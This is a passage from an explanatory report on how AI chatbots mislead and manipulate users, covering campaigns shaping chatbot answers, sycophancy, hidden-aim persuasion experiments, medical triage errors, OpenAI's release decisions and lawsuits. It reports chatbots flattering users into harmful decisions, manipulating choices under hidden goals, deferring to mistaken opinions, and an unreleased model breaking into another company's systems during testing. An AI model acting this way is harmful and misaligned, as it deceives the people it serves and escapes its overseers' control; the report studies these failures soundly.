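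Timing explains much of the difference between NPR's result and the Talarico case. Some of NPR's stories had been circulating for seven months, long enough for fact-checkers to answer them, while the chatbots were asked about the Talarico video within a day of its appearance. Chatbots will therefore look safer in an audit of old claims than they are during breaking news, and worse than they usually are in an audit of one new video.

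In an audit of 30 questions, a single answer changes a chatbot's score by more than three percentage points. The questions can also become less useful once the company has seen them. After NPR shared the failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, so it would score higher on a repeat of the test even if it handled new falsehoods no better.

Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and unlike normal use. That is a fair objection to using the figures to estimate how many people chatbots mislead, because an audit measures how chatbots answer questions about false claims, not how many people ask them. But rare questions can suddenly become common when a false story spreads, which is also when chatbots are least equipped to answer them.

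### Candidates who try to change the answers

American candidates spent much of 2026 trying to influence what chatbots said about them. One was Dustin Lloyd, who was running in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature. When somebody asked a chatbot whom to support, it recommended his opponent, citing her focus on small businesses. Lloyd added questions and answers about himself to his website, and the chatbot then favoured him.

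The New York Times doesn't say how many times anyone repeated the question, and chatbots often give different answers to the same question, so the edit may not be the only cause of the result. But the result is plausible because little information exists about most candidates for a state legislature, so a candidate's own website can supply much of what the chatbot finds. These are also the contests in which voters most often ask chatbots for help choosing.

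Lloyd used advice from CampSight, a tool launched in June by a group that supports young progressive candidates. Jordan Haines, the group's technology chief, told Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say. Haines has an interest in making this claim because he leads the team that built the tool. Beth Simone Noveck, who studies AI and democracy at Northeastern University, told The New York Times that language models are too changeable and unpredictable for anyone to control the process easily.

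Haines explained in WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) that chatbots run traditional web searches, so a candidate still has to appear in the results. The text on those pages matters more than it used to, because the chatbot tries to build a coherent account from it. A page that plainly answers a question such as "What would the candidate do about rent?" is more useful to a chatbot than one that offers a slogan.

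A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, describes a much more extensive plan that consultants pitched to Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. They proposed hundreds of pages designed for chatbots, along with Reddit posts and paid placements on sites that chatbots already cite. They would then keep changing the material until the chatbots' answers matched his platform. His campaign didn't respond to Reuters, and the report doesn't show that the campaign accepted the plan.

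Voters could see who was behind Lloyd's website, and nothing suggests that its content was false. A paid article on a seemingly independent site is different, because a chatbot may cite it as outside support for claims that came from the campaign itself. A campaign that hides its role is doing much the same thing as the operators who invented Ervin B. Hoskins, even if every claim is true.

It's hard to say how many voters such efforts could reach. The same Reuters report quotes an estimate that 25% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about a candidate while deciding how to vote, while in Pew's survey 8% of adults used chatbots for election information. Even at the lower figure, campaigns have reason to try, since a page written for chatbots costs little.

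## How chatbots steer users toward harmful choices

A chatbot can lead someone into a bad decision without any propagandist being involved. Sometimes it only has to agree with him.

### How a chatbot learns to agree

The usual explanation for sycophancy starts with the ratings used in post-training. If raters favour replies that take the user's side, even when others give better advice, the chatbot learns to agree more often, including with users who are wrong. Training can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Suppose raters pick the agreeable reply 60% of the time when two replies are otherwise equally good. The usual kind of reward model then scores the agreeable reply about 0.4 higher, the natural logarithm of 60/40. A common form of training, run to completion, multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(0.4/β), where β measures how strongly training keeps the chatbot close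 to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds grow about 55 times, and a chatbot that agreed half the time before training agrees about 98% of the time afterwards. Real training is less extreme, because raters also reward accuracy and developers can add examples of polite disagreement.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. The paper argues that training therefore rewards agreement, but it didn't test that. Developers do treat sycophancy as a fault, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much.

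A chatbot can do harm by agreeing with a user, even if it says nothing false. For example, a man might tell a chatbot that he has felt fine for months and is thinking of giving up his blood-pressure tablets, which make him tired. The chatbot replies that many people complain of tiredness and that it makes sense to ask whether a medicine is still worth taking. When he adds that his wife wants him to see the doctor first, the chatbot says that being second-guessed can be frustrating and that nobody knows better than he does how the tablets make him feel. He writes that he will stop tomorrow, and it tells him that taking an active part in decisions about your health is a good thing.

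All of that is true, but the chatbot never mentioned that high blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so he can't tell from feeling fine whether he still needs the tablets. By the end of the conversation his doubt had become a plan, and he may think he got a second opinion.

### Advice about quarrels

Cheng and colleagues tested how often 11 models endorsed things that users said they had done or might do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had decided that they had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. Given 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying or faking a signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

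That last figure counts only the replies that took a clear side, which for a typical model were 1,432 of 6,560. Across all replies, the models explicitly endorsed the act roughly one time in ten, not one in two. The tests ran between March and August 2025, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so the results also provide little evidence about the newest models.

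The researchers then tested how a chatbot's agreement affects people. In one experiment, 800 Americans described a real quarrel from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as justified, and the others with a version instructed to treat it as unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people who heard agreement rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the others did, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends.

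The effects were larger in two experiments where 1,605 people imagined being in a quarrel and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from a harsh chatbot making people feel guilty rather than an agreeable one making them stubborn. Cheng and colleagues reply that people often took neutral answers as agreement, and that their agreeable chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial ones do. They also had no independent judgement of who was at fault in the real quarrels, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. They did not check later whether anyone had apologised.

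Still, the study shows what agreement does, which the field experiment by Velez and colleagues couldn't. People trusted the agreeable chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Telling them that a reply came from an AI made them think less of the reply but didn't reduce its influence. The agreeable chatbot's replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel, which may be why people became less willing to make amends. Like the chatbot in the tablets example, it could mislead people by leaving things out.

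### Chatbots with a hidden aim

In other experiments, researchers give the chatbot a goal separate from the user's. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five recent models.

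| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People who noticed a bias named the books they thought were being promoted. The detection score is the average share of each person's named books that really were promoted, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

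Showing sponsored books first made little difference, but having the chatbot argue for them nearly tripled the share of people who chose one. This suggests that placing an advertisement beside an answer is much less persuasive than promoting the product in the answer itself. The labels barely helped. Hiding the persuasion weakened it, as one would expect from the field experiment on basic income, but shoppers were easier to fool than the participants in that experiment. When the chatbot was told to persuade and there were no labels, fewer than a quarter of shoppers reported any bias, perhaps because shoppers expect recommendations.

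It's not clear that anyone was harmed. The researchers chose which books to sponsor at random, so the sponsored books were as good as the others on average, and people were about as likely to keep a sponsored book as any other when offered a dollar for it. After learning about the persuasion, about 5% of people changed their minds and took the money. The harm would be greater if the sponsor were selling an expensive loan, but a book experiment can't show whether people would be as easily persuaded to take one.

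In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants hypothetical choices about either purchases or emotional problems. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be excessive or make the buyer dependent on the product, while a harmful response to an emotional problem might be self-blame.

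In the purchase scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases after talking with a chatbot that had a hidden aim, compared with 28% after talking with a neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 36% for the neutral chatbot.) In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42% and 13%. Most participants found the manipulative chatbots helpful. Each group had about 40 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

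In another group, the chatbot had a list of psychological tactics as well as a hidden aim, and participants switched to harmful options about as often. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind found something similar on a much larger scale, in nine studies of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. Participants chose between two invented investment funds or two invented health supplements, or gave their view of a public policy. The table shows how many of those who started on the opposite side from the chatbot switched.

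| Subject | Slanted information cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Telling the chatbot to manipulate people made no clear difference to how many changed sides on investments and policy, but it did change what the chatbot wrote. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative technique when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. A company that searched its chatbot's conversations for guilt trips would therefore miss much of the influence. It would also have trouble counting them, because the software used to detect the techniques agreed with human reviewers only 57% of the time on a set of difficult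 examples.

The weak result for health doesn't show that people are safe from manipulation on that subject. Participants found the chatbot repetitive and less helpful when discussing health, which may reflect its safety training. The chatbot also faced stronger competition, because the health cards contained what looked like other users' reviews.

The effects were smaller when real money was at stake. After the investment conversations, 60% to 62% of people staked at least part of a small bonus on the fund mix they had chosen, compared with 52% of those who had read cards. On policy and health, the chatbot had no clear effect on how people used their money. The investment task also had no wrong answer, since the hidden goal was sometimes to promote the safer fund. These studies show that a chatbot with a goal can change people's choices, and the harm depends on the goal.

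### Medical advice

A chatbot can give wrong medical advice without having a hidden aim. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes the NOHARM benchmark, which uses 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. A panel of 29 doctors rated 4,249 possible actions in these cases, such as ordering a scan or prescribing a drug. Software then compared each model's advice with the ratings.

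In the latest version, with tests running to June 2026, the researchers focused on 20 well-known models and four medical tools that search reference works. Following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the four medical tools did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. Even the worst system was less risky than doing nothing, which would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

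The scoring was strict, since the software often counted a step as missing if the model had only implied it. The cases were also too puzzling for a doctor to settle alone, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary questions from patients.

Wu and colleagues also had 101 American doctors work through the cases. The doctors wrote better plans with AI than with conventional resources, but they left out many of the AI's good suggestions and still scored below many of the AI systems working alone.

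Even less of what a model knows reaches people without medical training. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults short scenarios, such as a sudden and very severe headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group used their usual sources, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website.

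The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. In conversations with participants, the models mentioned one in 66% to 73% of cases. Fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers included one.

A model's test score can be very different from its users' outcomes, because a test supplies every relevant fact and marks only the model's answer. A patient has to know which symptoms matter, describe them, recognise the right suggestion and act on it. If the right condition comes up in 70% of conversations and users accept it in half of those, they end up with the right answer 35% of the time.

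Participants' first messages left out important information in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only a third of the suggestions were correct. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage with only small differences in wording, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

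When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with software that played the patient, the simulations didn't reproduce these failures. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and the scenarios they did poorly on differed from those that real people found hard. A developer that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients could get a badly misleading result.

The control group is the best available evidence of what people would have done without a chatbot. Its members had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with chatbot users, and were about as good at choosing what to do. Only 43% of all the choices were correct. On this evidence, people gained nothing by asking a chatbot instead of searching. But the study used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

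According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies. It was too cautious in 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) also reports that, in the same test, the odds of a different recommendation in borderline cases were about 12 times as high when the description included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms. Most of the changes were toward less urgent care. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 4 to 37 times, but it suggests that a chatbot can defer to a mistaken opinion even when a life may be at stake.

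The tests used written cases rather than real patients, and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests contributes to the failures researchers find.

Mistakes about urgency matter because many people ask a chatbot before they ask a doctor. *CARE-Bench* cites a survey in which 41% of Americans who used AI for health information said deciding whether to see a professional was a major reason. Even mediocre advice may help someone who would otherwise have ignored a symptom, but it can do much more harm to someone who would otherwise have called a doctor.

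Chatbots may be more useful to people who have already decided to get care. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an experiment offered to 5,960 American adults on the Google Health app. More people felt ready for their appointment and confident about what to ask after using a chatbot designed to prepare them than after using one with minimal instructions. They answered the survey immediately after the conversation, so the results don't show how the appointments went.

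*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports that patients randomly given access to a chatbot were afterwards less satisfied overall, found talking to their doctors less smooth and were less inclined to follow medical advice. Ignoring sound advice could harm them, though a patient who questions an unnecessary prescription may be better off. The paper attributes the direction of the chatbot's influence to cautious safety training, which developers didn't design around the needs of a health system.

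### Emotional reliance, delusion and self-harm

Many people also turn to chatbots for comfort or company. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious, and nearly half of adults under 30 had asked one for relationship advice.

In October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of them (roughly 1.2 million people) had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% (roughly 560,000) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% (roughly 1.2 million) showed signs of strong emotional attachment to the chatbot.

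These are a company's estimates of what people wrote, and they don't measure how many of those people the chatbot harmed. Some people have suicidal thoughts or delusions whether or not they use a chatbot, and some of the 1.2 million may have been looking for help and found it. Families who blame ChatGPT for a death have sued OpenAI, but an individual case has no comparison group to show what would have happened without the chatbot.

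Heavy chatbot use before a breakdown doesn't prove that the chatbot contributed to it. A man who is becoming paranoid may talk to a chatbot all night because he no longer trusts his friends. His records would show the same pattern whether the chatbot made him worse, made no difference or slowed his decline. Sycophancy gives a plausible reason to suspect that it made him worse, since an agreeable chatbot would elaborate on beliefs that a friend might question.

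Randomised experiments could separate these explanations, but researchers can't ethically give a very agreeable chatbot to people at risk of psychosis. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone whose health might make them vulnerable, so their study left out the people critics worry about most. Detecting rare harms also requires enormous trials. If one person in 10,000 would normally develop a delusion during the study and the chatbot doubled that risk, a trial with 10,000 people in each group would produce, on average, two cases among chatbot users and one in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer with a billion users could detect an effect of that size by comparing versions of its chatbot, if it were willing to run the study and publish the result.

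Experiments on ordinary emotional support are easier to run, and some have found benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, an app built to improve well-being. When asked what using it was like, 58% of participants described an improvement in their overall well-being. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary. An app designed around psychological research may also do more good than a general chatbot that people confide in.

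*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial in which participants had to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Emotional support made up 43% of conversations in the personal group but about 10% in the group that could choose any topic. The study concludes that this support was better only when people had chosen it, but that it changed their preferences even when they hadn't. If that also happens outside a trial, people could come to rely on a chatbot for comfort without getting much from it.

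## What developers knew, and what they did, before release

Critics say developers foresaw these harms and rushed their chatbots out anyway. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, which started the chatbot race with ChatGPT and faces dozens of lawsuits. Its own documents are the best evidence, especially where they count against the company. Press reports often rely on unnamed staff, and a legal complaint is one side's account until a court tests it.

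### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. It looked for misuse in the meantime and reported no strong evidence of it. Cornell researchers found that people rated the credibility of the full model's news stories at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a version half the size, so the full model seemed to add little. By November the delay had become much less useful, because two graduate students had published their own copy of the full model in August.

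Altman now considers the fear misplaced. But the episode shows that OpenAI was worried about machine-written disinformation more than three years before ChatGPT, and that it knew how to release a model slowly.

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public all at once on 30 November 2022, as a free "research preview". In the announcement, it warned that the chatbot sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers and would sometimes respond to harmful instructions. The following February, The New York Times reported that managers had told staff in mid-November to get a chatbot out within about two weeks, partly for fear that a rival would release one first. The technology had been tested for longer than those two weeks, because OpenAI already sold closely related models to programmers.

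OpenAI gave a much more detailed warning in March 2023 in GPT-4's system card, a report on the model's risks and how OpenAI tested for them. It wrote that GPT-4 could produce realistic news articles, tweets and emails aimed at particular readers. Its testers thought that with a human editor, the model could rival human propagandists in many areas. OpenAI also warned that people might check a mostly accurate chatbot less carefully, which would make its remaining errors more dangerous.

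These warnings were based on expert opinion and studies of older models, not on an experiment measuring how much GPT-4 could change people's minds. OpenAI therefore knew that misuse was possible, but not how large its effect would be.

OpenAI took some steps in response to the warnings. In the roughly seven months between the end of GPT-4's initial training and its release, more than 50 outside experts tried to make the model misbehave, and the company trained it to refuse more requests. Some of the public had access before that release, through Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks when OpenAI published the system card.

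OpenAI began to publish measurements of persuasion with GPT-4o. It compared the model's political material with articles by professional writers and found the model more persuasive in 3 of 12 cases, though not overall. It rated the model's persuasiveness in text as just reaching "medium" on a four-step scale from "low" to "critical". OpenAI published that rating in August 2024, three months after it released GPT-4o.

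### Reports of shorter testing

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI was giving testers less time than before. Testers had six months to test GPT-4, and one said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers had less than a week to test o3, a newer model. OpenAI said that automation had made testing more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

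Four days after that article, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it could now improve its models more often, so its tests had to keep up. This supports the reports that releases were speeding up, but it doesn't show that the tests had become worse.

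The new framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Even with those conditions, OpenAI has acknowledged in writing part of what critics say about competition, that one company's carelessness could lower another's standards.

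The tests in these reports mostly covered dangers such as help with weapons or hacking. More time might have made the tests more thorough without revealing anything about how a chatbot influences its users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what went wrong.

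The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but mainly to track progress. The only warning came from expert testers who spent time talking to the model. Some were concerned about its changed tone, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

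None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, the company's published rules for its models discouraged flattery, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance. The update scored well, but a few people were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

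OpenAI needed a different test more than it needed extra time. It had already tried the update on real users, but the trial missed the fault because it measured whether they liked the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to prefer an agreeable chatbot, so a longer trial with the same measure might have made the update look even better. A supporter of iterative deployment can point out that use after release exposed the fault in three days, and that OpenAI reversed the update.

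The company promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only a tester's impression. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

### Whether persuasion counts as a severe risk

The first version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, tracked four risks: persuasion, hacking, weapons of mass destruction, and a model's ability to act on its own. A model rated "critical" on persuasion could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium", the limit for release, when the company dropped the category in April 2025.

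The new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. To be tracked, a risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion doesn't meet the criteria but didn't explain which ones it fails. Measurement can't be the main obstacle, since OpenAI had already been measuring persuasion. It is harder to show that the risk is new, because propagandists managed without AI, or that it is immediate or impossible to remedy, because a shift in opinion is usually slow and reversible.

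OpenAI argued that many of the risks need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-made media. It would handle the rest by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, forbidding political manipulation in its rules for models, and investigating influence operations. These measures target misuse by customers and would do less about a model that became more persuasive by accident, as GPT-4o may have done between August 2024 and March 2025.

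Outside experts disagreed about the change. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion was no longer even listed as a risk for further research. He had considered its inclusion one of the old framework's best features. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed an update but criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. His objection matters for persuasion too, because Hackenburg and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to build their reward model.

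Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation, which they said built on the company's research into how AI manipulates people. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and this would likely cause severe harm. A company representative told Axios that Google had developed new tests for this, including experiments with human participants.

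The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), still marks the threshold as exploratory. If a model reaches it, Google must review the remaining risk and write a safety case, a reasoned argument that release is acceptable, before offering the model to the public. But the framework recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model, on the grounds that manipulation does its damage slowly and that society can defend itself. OpenAI makes a similar observation about speed, but uses it to help decide what to track at all.

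OpenAI has since returned to covering manipulation, though not in its main framework. In May, it published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The document covers harmful manipulation, including election interference, but sets levels only for hacking, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

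| Framework | Place of persuasion or manipulation | What could hold back a model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | One of four tracked risks | A rating above "medium" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not tracked | Nothing specific to persuasion |
| Google, September 2025, revised April 2026 | Exploratory threshold | Reaching the threshold without an acceptable safety case |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Listed for legal compliance | No set level |

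OpenAI's argument is reasonable for influence operations, because the harm depends on who uses the model and what they do with it. It is weaker for a model's general effect on its users, because a company's records don't show that effect and a randomised experiment could measure it before release.

The main framework is changing again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began rewriting it in August, after one of its unreleased models broke into another AI company's systems during testing. The immediate cause was hacking, not persuasion. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework to the company's newest model.

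### Lawsuits and investigations

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The law firm Tyson & Mendes writes that he began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April, and that his parents accuse the chatbot of encouraging and instructing him in self-harm. They allege that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's testing to a week to launch it before a Google event, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm but did not end the conversations.

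OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing in court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had violated its terms by getting around its safeguards. He died about two weeks before OpenAI released the April 2025 update, so the update can't explain his death. The suit concerns the earlier version of GPT-4o, so reversing the update would not have addressed the family's complaint.

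*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines rely partly on strict product liability, arguing that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. Under this doctrine, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, so the family could win without proving all its allegations about warnings inside OpenAI.

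In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and other chatbot companies. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that they linked "sycophantic and delusional" answers to at least six deaths. They asked for more safety testing, product recall procedures, and the separation of safety decisions from revenue decisions. They complained that the companies had done too little about harms that were already public. OpenAI said it shared their concerns and was working to recognise distress better.

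Florida made the most direct accusation of foreknowledge in a suit filed against OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The state alleged that they knowingly released a dangerous product, put speed ahead of safety and ignored experts inside and outside the company. In its announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's office also accused the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings", but the announcement doesn't identify any of those warnings.

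Two shootings prompted Florida's action. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people involved to seek real-world support, and that it had cooperated with the police. In a private suit over one of the shootings, at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida's charge, however, is about a general danger, which a company can know of without being able to tell which user will turn violent.

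Later in June, several states subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation into users' safety. A subpoena is a legal demand for information and makes no allegations, so it isn't evidence of what the company knew. OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" and cited its age prediction, parental tools and other protections.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of deception, for claiming that its products were safe when they were not. They cite whistleblowers as evidence that OpenAI should have known of the dangers, and accuse it of rushing from one model to the next with too little testing. They also allege that ChatGPT manipulates users into depending on it through sycophancy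 and imitated emotion.

In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Levy (2026) reports that OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children and wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The company added that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, though that is little reassurance about the few who use it for hours. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the states' allegations may predate the version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August, but the states doubt that version is any safer.

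The reported rulings are procedural, and neither settles whether ChatGPT caused a death or what OpenAI knew. In February 2026 a California court brought together 12 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines' suit, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December the number had reached 33, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports. In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. He found too little overlap with related state cases to justify stopping it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

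None of these actions is mainly about political persuasion. The states come closest when they accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as trustworthy, but the harms they emphasize are suicide, violence, delusions, bad medical and financial advice, and the misuse of children's data. The law probably explains much of this, because a bereaved family can identify a victim and a loss, while a voter whose opinion moved by a few points may not know it happened and would struggle to say how it harmed her.

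### Foreknowledge and haste

OpenAI's own documents show that it knew its models could write propaganda and state falsehoods convincingly. It had feared their use for propaganda since 2019, and it warned of false answers on the day it launched ChatGPT. The evidence that it knew about sycophancy is weaker. Staff knew of the general risk and some testers sensed a problem with the April update, but OpenAI had not measured how bad it was. Much of the best evidence on the persuasive power of long conversations appeared only in 2025 and 2026. The claim that managers suppressed warnings rests so far on allegations.

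A published warning counts against a developer when the developer could have acted on it and didn't. Treating every warning as an admission of fault would give companies a reason to stop publishing them. OpenAI acted on some of the risks it described in GPT-4. It has less excuse over sycophancy, because its staff had already discussed the problem and it could have written a test for it.

The evidence of haste varies by release. OpenAI took nine months over GPT-2 and about seven over GPT-4, which is hard to call reckless. Press reports of a two-week push for ChatGPT and a week of tests for GPT-4o support the critics, as does OpenAI's acknowledgement of a faster pace in 2025. The April update is a poor example of racing competitors, because OpenAI attributed the decision to users' approval and did not mention a competitor.

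The record therefore supports the claim that developers foresaw the kinds of harm, but does not show that they foresaw the scale. It gives moderate support to the charge that they rushed the releases. Internal messages from 2022 and 2024 could show whether anyone asked for more time and, if so, why managers refused. If the lawsuits continue, the plaintiffs will be able to demand those messages.

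## Which safeguards work and what the law requires

OpenAI's case for early release depends partly on safeguards improving with use. By 2026 researchers had tested several safeguards in randomised trials. A short warning halved a chatbot's persuasive effect, but labels, which some laws require, did not reduce the effect of AI-written messages.

### Inside the model

Trained refusals work best when the request itself reveals the harm, as when someone asks for an invented vaccine study. But a request for the best arguments against a housing tax looks the same whether it comes from a student or a foreign propagandist, and a model that refused both would be much less useful.

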